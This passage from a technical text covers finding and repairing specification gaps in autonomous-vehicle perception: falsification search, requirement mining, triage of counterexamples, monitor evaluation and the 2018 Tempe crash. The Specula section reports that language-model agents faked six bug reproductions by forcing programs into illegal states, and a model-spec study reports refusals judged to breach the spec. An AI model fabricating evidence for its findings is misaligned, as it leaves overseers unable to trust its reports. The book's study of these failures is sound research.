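A search also needs a description of which scenarios it may try. Engineers can write one in a scenario language such as Scenic, which *ScenicProver* builds on. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. For example, a program might place a car travelling at 30 to 50 km/h on a two-lane road, a parked van 15 to 30 m ahead, and a pedestrian behind the van who starts to walk when the car comes close. Each run draws one scene that satisfies these conditions. VerifAI, a toolkit that works with Scenic, can then search the possible scenes for violations of a temporal-logic formula.

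The description of allowed scenarios keeps the search from placing pedestrians in mid-air, but it also excludes any danger that whoever wrote it forgot. The choice of inputs strongly affects what the search finds. When Jin and colleagues looked for rapid gear changes, they found the shortest one only after they barred the search from pressing both pedals at once and let it control when the car first accelerated.

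The run with the lowest robustness may also be so improbable that it hardly matters. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers originally developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most likely failure instead. It treats disturbances, such as a lost camera frame or a pedestrian's sudden step, as random events. If p(uᵢ) is the probability of the disturbance at step i, given what has happened so far, the program maximises

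Σ log p(uᵢ)

over the runs that end in a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

Suppose the detector fails if the camera loses three particular frames. If each loss has an independent probability of 1%, the probability of this failure is one in a million. Suppose the detector also fails when the sun is very low, which happens in one run in 1,000, and the pedestrian wears a dark coat, as one in 20 do. That combination is 50 times as likely, so the search should report it first, even if the three lost frames produce a worse score. The ranking depends on how accurate the probabilities are, and engineers often have to guess how frequently people do unexpected things.

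### Mining a requirement from a system

All these searches assume that someone has chosen the numbers in the contract. Jin and colleagues wanted to help engineers whose companies had working controllers but only vague requirements, such as that a signal "should eventually settle". Their method takes a template formula with unknown parameters and finds values for them.

1. Simulate the system a few times.
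2. Find the tightest parameter values for which every run so far satisfies the formula.
3. Search for a run that violates the resulting formula.
4. If the search finds one, add it to the collection and return to step 2. Otherwise, report the formula.

For the pedestrian detector, the template could be

□ ( d ≤ 25 → ◇[0,τ] report )

with an unknown delay τ. Suppose the longest delay in the first runs is 0.3 seconds. The program proposes 0.3, and the search finds a foggy run with a delay of 0.42. The next proposal is 0.42, and the search finds a delay of 0.47. If it then finds nothing worse, the program reports a requirement of 0.47 seconds.

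Step 2 is fast for many templates because changing a parameter in one direction can only make the formula easier to satisfy. Any run that meets a limit of 0.5 seconds also meets one of 0.6. The program can therefore repeatedly halve the range that contains the tightest value. To find a delay between 0 and 2 seconds to the nearest hundredth, it needs about eight checks instead of 200. Jin and colleagues use an automatic solver to check whether a template's parameters have this one-directional effect.

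Two parameters may have many equally tight answers, so the engineer has to choose which to tighten first. The researchers looked for limits on how quickly a simulated car with an automatic gearbox could reach 100 mph and how fast its engine had to turn. When they prioritized time, the car took 12.2 seconds with the engine at up to 4,997 revolutions per minute (rpm), whereas prioritizing engine speed kept it below 3,300 rpm but took about 50 seconds.

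They ran the method with two search tools, S-TaLiRo and their own extension of Breach.

| Mined requirement for the gearbox | Result with S-TaLiRo | Simulations | Result with Breach | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum car speed and engine speed | 155 mph, 4,858 rpm | 255 | 155 mph, 4,858 rpm | 496 |
| Shortest time to 100 mph | 12.2 s | 18,284 | 12.2 s | 411 |
| Shortest stay in second gear | 1.79 s | 130 | 0.10 s | 1,015 |

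The last row shows the main technical weakness of mining. Engineers using only S-TaLiRo would have wrongly concluded that the car always stays in second gear for at least 1.79 seconds. Jin and colleagues caution that they had tuned Breach, their own tool, more carefully than S-TaLiRo, so the table does not show that Breach is generally better.

### A bug in a diesel engine controller

The researchers then applied the method to an industrial model of a diesel engine's air supply, built from more than 4,000 blocks in Simulink, a graphical modelling language. The model's inputs were the fuel injection rate and the engine speed, and the output of interest was the intake manifold pressure.

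They first looked for the highest pressure after a sudden increase in fuel, using the template □ (x < π), where x is the pressure and π the unknown limit. The search disproved seven proposed limits and failed to disprove the eighth. This took 7,000 simulations over 13 hours, or about 7 seconds per simulation.

Next they wanted to know how quickly the pressure settled close to its target. With x now standing for the difference from the target, the template was

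□[τ,∞) ( |x| < π )

which means that from time τ onwards the error stays below π. The designers cared more about a short settling time, provided that the error stayed within 10% of the signal's amplitude. After four rounds, however, the mined settling time was almost at the end of the simulation, and the error was still too large. The search had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating. The designers confirmed that this was a real bug, which the researchers traced to a wrong value in a lookup table.

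An ordinary falsification tool would have needed a formula describing the oscillation, including its size and start time, but nobody had known to look for it. Trying to prove that the pressure settled revealed the problem without such a formula.

### What the system does and what it should do

The obvious objection to mining is that mined rules describe what the system does, whereas a requirement should describe what it ought to do. If a detector takes 0.9 seconds to report people in fog, the method will mine a limit of 0.9 seconds, and the detector will pass. In the gearbox example, the engineers wanted the car to stay below 120 mph and the engine below 4,500 rpm, but neither limit held. The search found no violations of the mined limits of 155 mph and 4,858 rpm, but this does not make them safe.

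The objection is right about using mined values directly as safety requirements. Someone still has to compare the 0.9 seconds with the delay that the car's speed and brakes allow. In the engine example, the designers already knew that the pressure ought to settle and how large an error they could accept. They needed that knowledge to interpret the mined settling time.

However, engineers can also use mined rules to document an old controller whose developers have left, to detect when a new version of the software behaves differently from the previous one, or to correct a contract whose guarantees are too strong. Hoxha and colleagues note that engineers often cannot change a design after finding a violation, and should then change its guarantees instead.

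The search can prove only violations. A run with a delay of 0.47 seconds proves that the detector violates every contract with a shorter limit, but the search may have missed a slower run. Hoxha and colleagues therefore report the parameter values for which a requirement fails and make no claim about the other values. Safety engineers can still use these results to rule out guarantees that the system would violate.

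### Stress tests without a formal language

Some specifications have no formal version to search against. Companies that develop large language models publish documents, often called model specs or constitutions, that describe in ordinary language how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for gaps in such documents by creating requests in which two values conflict. For instance, if a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting that promises a 50% saving from moving to cloud computing, with no caveats, a model has to choose between following the instruction and giving sound business advice.

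The researchers started with 3,307 values that appeared in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write a request for each pair, along with versions that favoured one value over the other. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios, and they focused their analysis on a varied subset of about 300,000. They gave the scenarios to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

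Without a formula, they could not calculate robustness, so they used disagreement between the models to guide the search. The idea is that models trained on a clear rule should give similar answers, whereas an unclear rule leaves room for different ones. For each value in a pair, a language model rated every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement for a scenario is the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for one value or the other, whichever is larger. A score of 1.5 or more counts as high, which means that at least two models differ by at least 3 points. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement among most of the models.

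To connect disagreement with faults in a specification, the researchers tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification publicly available at the time. Three language models judged the answers, and an answer was flagged if most of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | At least one of the five models flagged | All five flagged |
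|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those with high disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is more informative because, when five models give very different answers, at least one should usually be acceptable. If all five fail, the specification may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues read examples and found such conflicts. Under one principle, a model should assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. For some requests with possible research uses, a model therefore violates a principle whether it answers or refuses. This resembles the conflict between braking for a pedestrian and not braking in front of a lorry, but here no solver could prove the conflict. The five models also share a developer, so a common fault in their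 training could explain some of the failures.

The method finds only gaps on which models disagree. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, the refusals violated the Model Spec's instruction to present any point of view, although the models may have been following its principles on factual accuracy. A search for disagreement alone would have missed this case. A gap could also go unnoticed when the judges approve every answer. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges approved all the answers because the specification gave them no basis for preferring the more helpful ones.

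The researchers could not reliably establish whether a given answer complied. Of 5,000 answers, the judge models Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 flagged 48.1%, 36.5% and 35.5% as non-compliant, respectively. Pairs of judges agreed on about 72% of answers on average, but judges flagging answers at random at these rates would agree on about 52%. The researchers report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the scenarios with the highest disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases if a majority of judges had to object, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough.

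Two correct programs that check the same run against an STL contract give the same verdict. The judges of the Model Spec often reached opposite verdicts on the same answer, and the researchers traced most of these differences to how the judges interpreted the text, not to carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. One judge, o3, accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while another, Claude 4 Sonnet, rejected it because it left out well-established science. The Model Spec requires factual accuracy but does not make clear whether an omission counts as a violation.

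## Deciding whether the contract or the system is wrong

A counterexample proves that a run violates the contract, but the system may not be at fault. The contract may be too strict, the simulator may have produced something impossible, or the run may lie outside the operational design domain (ODD). Engineers call the choice between these explanations triage. If they choose wrongly, they may retrain a detector that was good enough, or loosen a contract that had just exposed a real danger.

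### Four verdicts on a late report

The car in the first braking example travels at 10 m/s, and its detector must report a pedestrian within 0.5 seconds of that person coming within 25 m. A search might find a run in which the report takes 0.8 seconds. On a dry road, the car would still stop 2 m short of the pedestrian.

On this road the car avoids the pedestrian with any delay below 1 second, which suggests that the contract is too strict. If the detector had taken 1.2 seconds to report the pedestrian, the car would have needed 27 m, and the detector would be at fault. On a damp road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², even 0.8 seconds is too long, because the car needs 25.5 m. The verdict then depends on whether the ODD includes damp roads.

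| Verdict | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| System fault | The run is realistic, repeatable and within the ODD, and the safety requirement fails or nearly fails | Retrain or redesign the component and keep the contract |
| Contract fault | The safety requirement would hold in every run that a looser contract allows, or it fails in a run that the present contract allows | Loosen or tighten the contract, with limits derived from the requirement |
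| Simulator fault | The failure disappears when testers repeat the run or change simulators, or the recorded scene is impossible | Correct the simulator and run the scenario again |
| Outside the ODD | A condition exceeds a limit that engineers wrote down before the search | Restrict the search, and make sure the car avoids or handles the condition |

One harmless run is not enough evidence to loosen a contract. The designers may have chosen the 0.5-second limit to leave room for a pedestrian who walks towards the car. Anyone who wants to raise the limit first has to redo the calculation for every speed, surface and movement the contract allows.

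They also have to know what caused the violation. *Search-based Trace Diagnostic for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) points out that a checker can confirm a violation without identifying the part of the formula or the signal values responsible. In one of its examples, a car violates a rule by coming within 7 m of another vehicle without braking, and it does so in all four driving scenarios, including normal driving. The verdict "violated" doesn't show whether the car never brakes when it should or the rule demands braking when there is no need.

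Runs that satisfy the contract but end in harm need the same review. SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, met its main requirement by braking at the first possible image and still hit a woman who was running towards the car. A search for violations would miss this run, so testers have to record collisions and near misses separately from the contract. Yang and Wang's triage step covers only violations, which it sorts into contract shortcomings and true hazards, with no category for a faulty simulation.

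### Failures that come from the simulator

The easiest check is to run the scenario again. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that when scenarios were repeated in the driving simulator CARLA, the positions of pedestrians and vehicles deviated from their average by up to 59 cm. On the damp road above, the car needed 50 cm more than it had, so a 59 cm deviation could decide whether it hit the pedestrian. The researchers consider a deviation of 1 cm acceptable. CARLA achieved that only when the computer ran at 75% of its capacity or less and the simulation stopped at the first collision.

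*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes such differences to rounding, timing and the order in which parts of the program run. Each effect is tiny, but they accumulate over a simulation until the same test passes on one run and fails on the next. In the experiments for *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of tests behaved like this, and the researchers discarded them. Discarding them is reasonable when building a dataset, but risky in triage. A scenario that fails in three runs out of ten may put the detector near its limit, and real traffic varies by much more than 59 cm.

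Some simulator faults are simple record-keeping errors. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians it managed to place in the scene. If testers take the ground truth from their request, the test can report that a detector missed a pedestrian who was never there. Someone who looks at the images will notice this at once.

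Repeating a simulation does not expose a simulator fault that occurs every time, such as unrealistic rain. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, therefore ran lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On one 70 m road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. They count a failure as valid only if it recurs in the other simulators. By that standard, 47% of the failures found by searching with one simulator were valid, compared with 70% when the search used two simulators and favoured scenarios that gave similar results in both.

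Agreement between simulators is useful evidence, but requiring it can lead engineers to dismiss a real failure. If only one simulator renders glare properly, only that one will reveal a detector's trouble with a low sun, and engineers who require agreement will classify the failure as invalid. Simulators can also share a mistake. Before dismissing a failure, an engineer should therefore be able to identify what the simulator got wrong.

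### Failures outside the stated conditions

*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) calls a failure "spurious" when it occurs because a test breaks the system's assumptions about its environment. For example, an airliner's autopilot cannot climb if the pilot holds the nose down. The paper's method collects many passing and failing tests, learns simple rules that separate them, and leaves an expert to decide which rules describe spurious failures.

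One system was an autopilot that had to reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. The method showed that the autopilot failed when, for the first 300 seconds, the pitch setting was at or below −28 and the throttle was at or below 0.1. The researchers then consulted the handbook for the aircraft, a De Havilland Beaver, which states that to climb, the pilot must set enough throttle and must not point the nose down. The failures therefore came from an assumption missing from the contract, and the handbook that supports this assumption predated the test.

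The learned rules are only suggestions. On average, 72% of the tests they predicted would fail did fail, so an engineer who excluded everything covered by a rule would also exclude conditions in which the system works. Jodat and colleagues add that even spurious failures call for safeguards, because a pilot's mistake or a faulty sensor can produce the same inputs in service.

*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) starts from a single failing run and looks for the smallest change to its inputs that makes it pass. In one example, a cruise controller must stay at least 50 m behind the car ahead, and it succeeds if that car never decelerates at more than 0.5 m/s² in the first 5 seconds. This condition shows an engineer where to look, but it would be a bad limit for an operational design domain (ODD) because drivers brake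 harder than that at almost every traffic light.

Such explanations can also include irrelevant conditions. In the paper's gearbox example, the engine exceeds its speed limit within 10 seconds, but two of the three suggested conditions concern the throttle and brake after 16 seconds, too late to have caused the violation.

If engineers may redraw the ODD after seeing a counterexample, they can dismiss any failure by excluding the conditions in which it occurred. Sometimes there is good reason to narrow the ODD, and Li and colleagues do so deliberately when they look for the lighting in which a camera-guided aircraft can land safely. But a narrower ODD restricts the product, and the operator has to be able to recognise and avoid the excluded conditions.

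### Repairing a contract without emptying it

Once engineers decide the contract is wrong, they can repair it by loosening the guarantee or narrowing the trigger. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) shows both repairs on a simulated car whose engine must not exceed 4,650 revolutions per minute (rpm). In one run, the engine reached about 4,765 rpm.

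- The first repair raises the limit to 4,800 rpm. The run now passes with 35 rpm to spare.
- The second keeps the limit but suspends it once the throttle has stayed at 96.3% or above for 2.56 seconds. The run passes because the rule no longer applies when the engine exceeds 4,650.

A program that only has to make the run pass might choose either. Babikian and colleagues therefore also score how comfortably the runs satisfy the new rule, how close it is to the original wording, whether it makes sense, and whether its trigger still holds in the runs. These scores count against the suspended limit, which holds vacuously just when it matters. The researchers also want repairs to remain informative, which rules out a limit of 46,500 rpm. (Their example of a better limit, 4,750, is too low for the run they illustrate.)

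They define a repaired requirement as correct if every recorded run satisfies it. This makes the system's behaviour the standard, as it is when engineers mine requirements from a system. The scores would be the same whether or not 4,800 rpm damages the engine.

*Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) allows changes only to time limits. In its example, a lift must arrive within 30 seconds of a call but can take up to 60 seconds once its main motor has failed.

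1. A model checker searches a formal model of the system for a run that violates the formula.
2. If there is none, the algorithm returns the formula.
3. Otherwise it changes the time limit just enough for that run to pass, and returns to step 1.
4. If no time limit would let the run pass, it reports that no repair exists.

Suppose the detector's limit is 0.5 seconds. The model checker finds a run with a delay of 0.7 seconds, so the limit becomes 0.7. It then finds a run with a delay of 0.9 seconds, so the limit becomes 0.9. If there are no slower runs, 0.9 seconds is the strictest limit that the system meets. This limit is acceptable on the dry road, because the car needs 24 of the 25 m available. If the detector never reports in one of the runs, no limit is long enough, and the engineers have to repair the detector.

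Restricting the repair to time limits prevents the program from hiding a violation by narrowing the trigger. The algorithm also proves that the system would violate any stricter limit, whereas mining from simulations can miss a slow run. However, the proof requires a formal model of the whole system, and nobody has one for a neural network that processes street scenes.

### How verdicts divide in practice

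*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides rare figures on how often the system is at fault. The tool it describes, also called Specula, tests system software such as databases. Agents built on a language model read a program's source code, then write a formal model of the program and a set of rules it should obey. A model checker then looks for violations. A violation may come from a bug in the program, a mistake in the model, a mistaken rule, or some combination.

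The agents decide by trying to reproduce the violation in the real program, forcing the same sequence of events. Of the violations that reached this stage across 48 systems, 47.5% were real bugs. The agents dismissed another 48.8% on evidence from the system and used them to repair the model or its rules. They referred the rest to the user, including 1.0% that they believed to be bugs but could not reproduce.

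A team that treated every violation as a bug would therefore have been wrong in about half the cases. One mistaken rule, for network software that manages a link with two gateways, required that the gateways never both be on standby. The model checker found four counterexamples one after another, all of them legitimate situations, such as the moment when one gateway hands over to the other. The agents needed four revisions to get the rule right.

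The agents' verdicts are not independent evidence, but developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the researchers reported. The choice of language model also mattered. With a weaker model, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction stage. The agents recognised 33 of them as false but faked reproductions of the other six by putting the program into an illegal state. The person or machine giving the verdict should not be able to alter the evidence.

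The even split probably does not hold for pedestrian detectors. An engineer can replay a program's events in a chosen order, but cannot easily recreate a low sun and a half-hidden pedestrian on a real street.

### The FAME experiment

Yang and Wang's framework, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), turns contracts into monitors that check the system's signals while it runs. They tested it on YOLOv4, an object-detection network, with a forward-facing camera in CARLA. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time the network needed.

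The tests covered 100 nominal scenarios, with clear visibility and ordinary traffic, and 100 hard ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In the hard scenarios, the detector failed 31 times without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor flagged 29 of these failures (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in the nominal scenarios.

| Measure | Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
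| Failures flagged | 29 of 31 | 79% to 99% |
| False alarms in nominal scenarios | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% |

Yang and Wang used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate the interval for false alarms, and the same method gives the interval for detections. A monitor with a true detection rate of 79% would still flag 29 or more of 31 failures in about one experiment in 40. The result is therefore compatible with a monitor that misses one failure in five.

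Both figures are rates per scenario, but a driver wants to know how many false alarms to expect in a week. If the true false-alarm rate were 3.6% and the car met 20 pedestrians a day (an invented figure) in situations like the nominal ones, there would be about five a week. The detection rate also doesn't measure timing. A warning that comes too late for the car to stop counts the same as one that comes 2 seconds earlier. If a scenario contains two failures, one flag may be enough for it to count as detected.

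The intervals also cover only chance variation between similar scenarios. The researchers built the hard scenarios to expose weaknesses, so 31 failures in 100 does not estimate the failure rate on real streets. They do not report repeating the failed runs or trying them in another simulator. They counted false alarms only in the nominal scenarios, not in the 69 hard scenarios the detector passed, where rain and fog make false alarms more likely.

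### Three versions of one contract

The requirement for the test covers "any object classified as a pedestrian" within 30 m in front of the car. While the object is in that area, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang write that they formalised this sentence, but the only complete pedestrian formula they print with a confidence limit is the one from the previous section, which requires the confidence to meet the limit at only one moment within each tenth of a second. Elsewhere they give an even stricter reading, in which confidence must never drop below 0.8 within 30 m.

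The difference matters for one of the failures the monitor flagged, in which a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames before it recovered.

| Version | Do three weak frames in a row violate it? |
|---|---|
| Never below 0.8 | Yes |
| Above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames | Only if the test counts fewer than 30 frames |
| Above 0.8 at some moment within 0.1 s | Only at fewer than 30 frames per second |

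Three frames are more than 10% of the total only if the total is less than 30. A camera that takes 30 frames a second reaches that number in one second, and most pedestrians stay in view for longer. At the same frame rate, the printed formula also accepts the run, because a good frame follows exactly 0.1 seconds after the first weak one. The paper states neither the frame rate nor the length of the window. Its template for counting good frames within a window would suit the sentence much better than the printed formula.

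The verdict on the mailbox run is open to question. The detector never lost the pedestrian, and a brief dip to 0.6 may not have affected the car. Yang and Wang consider the dip a potentially critical failure because the car might have been deciding whether to turn at that moment. Settling this would require simulating the car's response.

The trigger has a larger gap, similar to the one in the dressing robot's rule about losing track of its user. The contract applies only to objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians, so it holds vacuously for anyone the detector misses entirely.

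The monitor did catch one case in which the detector lost a pedestrian completely, for 12 frames when the car turned into a low sun. It flagged the error because a tracked pedestrian had vanished without leaving the area. This rule is sensible, but it isn't in the printed formula, and it cannot catch the omission of a pedestrian the detector has never detected.

### Two pedestrians labelled "statue"

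In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently gave the pedestrian another label, such as "statue". Yang and Wang rightly call this a specification gap, since the monitor did exactly what its contract required. They propose an additional rule:

□ ( is_ped_truth → ¬ is_statue_AI )

The detector must not label a real pedestrian a statue. A tester can check this rule in the CARLA simulator, but a monitor on the road can't because it has no ground truth. The rule therefore belongs in the test contract, and the monitor needs a substitute based on signals that the car has. For instance, the monitor could raise an alarm if a "statue" moves, although it would miss a pedestrian who is standing still.

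The proposed rule is also too narrow. A detector that labels the next pedestrian a mannequin, or reports nothing, would still satisfy it. A test contract based on ground truth could instead require a pedestrian label for every sufficiently visible person within 30 m, which would cover all these cases.

The paper doesn't make clear what standard Yang and Wang used to count the 31 failures. They write that they logged every instance in which the detector's output violated the formal property. But the two missed "statue" runs did not violate that property, or the monitor would have flagged them. Yang and Wang must have used some other standard for at least these two, probably the simulator's ground truth.

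The meaning of the 93.5% depends on how failures were counted. If they were all counted from ground truth, the figure measures how well the contract captures real failures. If most were counted using the property itself, the figure mostly measures whether the monitor's output matches its own contract, which a correct program's output would do every time. The count might then omit other pedestrians whom the detector never reported.

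### Moving the threshold

Yang and Wang adjust thresholds and time windows to reduce false alarms while still detecting failures. At first, an engineer may be able to reduce false alarms and catch more failures at the same time. After that, a stricter contract catches more failures but also rejects more harmless runs. The following invented example uses a contract that requires a minimum confidence.

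| Required confidence | Dangerous runs flagged (of 40) | Harmless runs flagged (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 28 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 37 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 39 | 90 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 catches three more dangerous runs but adds 18 false alarms, or six for each additional catch. This ratio would be much higher on the road, where dangerous runs are much rarer than in a test designed to find them. If only one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, then among a million encounters the stricter contract would catch 75 more of the 1,000 dangerous ones (7.5%) and add about 45,000 false alarms among the rest (4.5%), or about 600 for each additional catch.

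Whether 600 alarms are acceptable for one avoided collision depends on what the car does after each alarm. If it slows down slightly, they may be. If it makes an emergency stop each time, the driver behind may run into it, and the stricter contract could cause more harm than it prevents. Engineers therefore cannot choose the threshold without knowing the car's response, and the same safety analysis should cover both.

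Changing the window has a similar effect. If a pedestrian remains in view for 100 frames, a 90% rule over the whole period allows ten bad frames in a row. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 10 m during those ten frames. Applying the same rule to every ten consecutive frames allows only one bad frame in any ten, but it will also flag many brief, harmless dips. Neither adjustment would have caught the "statue" pedestrians.

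### Repairs that fit only the known failures

Engineers can adjust a contract until it gives the right verdict on every run they have seen, but they may only have fitted it to those runs, as with the rule about statues. Cheng and colleagues found the same problem in Specula's repairs. One case involved Kudu, a storage system that keeps copies of the same log on several computers. To make the formal model reproduce a recorded run, an agent changed the model so that a computer could overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived.

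The repaired model matched the recording, but it allowed a delayed message to delete an entry the system had already committed, which the real program would not do. Specula exposed the mistake by checking the model against a general rule that no two computers may disagree about committed entries. In the correct repair, a computer deletes entries only if they conflict with the new ones.

After each change to the contract, the engineers should confirm that it still rejects all the known harmful runs and still accepts the known harmless ones. They also need a standard that does not come from the counterexamples, such as whether the car hits anyone.

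Runs used to shape a contract cannot show how well it works on new runs. Suppose a team tries 50 combinations of threshold and window, each of which raises a false alarm on 3% of harmless runs on average. Each combination then has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 harmless runs without an alarm (0.97¹⁰⁰). If the results were independent, there would be about a 91% chance that at least one combination did so. The team would actually test all 50 on the same runs, so the chance would be lower, but the best score would still make the contract look better than it is.

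The usual remedy is to keep some scenarios out of tuning. Yang and Wang tuned their parameters on both nominal and difficult data and mention no held-out set. If the tuning data included the 100 nominal scenarios, the absence of false alarms is much weaker evidence than the interval suggests.

How engineers divide the scenarios also matters. A search often returns dozens of versions of the same failure, with the mailbox a few centimetres to the left or right. If some versions go into the tuning set and others into the held-out set, the contract will pass the final test because it was tuned on nearly identical scenarios. All the mailbox scenarios should go into the same set. Once a held-out failure has led to a repair, that scenario becomes part of the tuning data.

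### When to stop

The loop needs a stopping rule, and finding nothing new is a poor one by itself, because the same search may keep looking in the same places. Cheng and colleagues run Specula within a limit on time or cost. All their recorded runs settled on a stable result, and no rule or model needed more than four repairs. However, reaching a time or cost limit doesn't show whether a safety contract is good enough.

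A more defensible rule starts with a tolerated failure rate. Before the final test, the team freezes the contract, the detector and the simulator, and gives every known counterexample a written verdict. It then draws new scenarios at random from the ODD. These must not come from a search for failures, because its results cannot be used to estimate how often failures occur. The team counts two kinds of failure: any harmful run, even if it satisfies the contract, and any violation that would require another change.

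If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this chance at or below α when the failure rate is p, the team needs

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

runs without a failure. For a rate of one in 1,000 and a chance of 5%, this is 2,995 runs.

A team that fails will repair something and try again with new scenarios. Even if its repairs achieve nothing, it may eventually pass by luck. With a 5% chance each time, the probability of passing at least once in ten attempts is 40%. The team can keep the total chance of a lucky pass to at most 5% by allowing a 2.5% chance on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and halving the chance for each later attempt. The first attempt then needs 3,688 runs, the second 4,380 and the third 5,073.

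The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* took about 13 minutes each, so 3,688 runs would take one computer 33 days, or 30 computers a little over a day. A car manufacturer could afford this, but one failure in 1,000 encounters would still be far too many for a car that meets pedestrians every day. Testing against a limit of one in a million would take about 3.7 million runs on the first attempt.

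The calculation also assumes that the random scenarios resemble the traffic that the car will meet, wheelchair users included.

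## Gaps that come to light after deployment

Some specification gaps appear only when a car drives on public roads, as two crashes show. Investigators reconstructed both to within fractions of a second. The first killed a person in Tempe in 2018. In the second, a driverless car dragged a woman along a road in San Francisco in 2023.

Some of the mistakes in these crashes were detection failures, not specification gaps. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the car's rules would still let it hurt someone if it perceived everything correctly.

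### Tempe, 2018

The Uber car was a test vehicle with an operator in the driver's seat. Its software predicted where an object would go partly from the object's class. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the rules were roughly these:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.
- An object of class "other" would stay where it was.
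- A pedestrian away from a crossing had no assumed destination, although the software could extrapolate from the person's speed if the class remained "pedestrian".
- When an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

The NTSB published the car's record of the woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
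| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other in turn | along the next lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the system always predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane. The misclassifications were detection failures. The rules for pedestrians also had a specification gap, because the design had, in the NTSB's words, no "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The last rule made both problems worse because it relied on stable classifications, which the detector did not provide.

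A second gap was in the braking rules. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and left the operator to act. After that, it braked hard only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

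The software followed these rules in Tempe. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and sounded the alert one second later. The rules assumed an attentive operator, but the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

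The one-second pause has attracted most of the attention, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the limit on changes in deceleration mattered more. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 m/s. Suppose it had begun to brake at once. At 5 m/s³ it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and it would have hit her at about 56 km/h instead of 63. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, removed the pause and allowed hard braking to soften a collision. Under the new rules the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. (These figures ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.)

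A contract that only forbids collisions would not expose this gap, because both impacts violate it. The search would have to score impact speed as well.

The missing rule for pedestrians should have been easy to find, because Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. However, the test needed the real perception component, with its changing labels. If a simulator had instead given the prediction software a steady label of "pedestrian", the software could have extrapolated the pedestrian's path, and the test might have missed the problem.

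Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which correctly classified the woman from 88 m away and braked in time. This is weak evidence that the repair works in other situations, because the engineers already knew which crash it had to prevent.

### San Francisco, 2023

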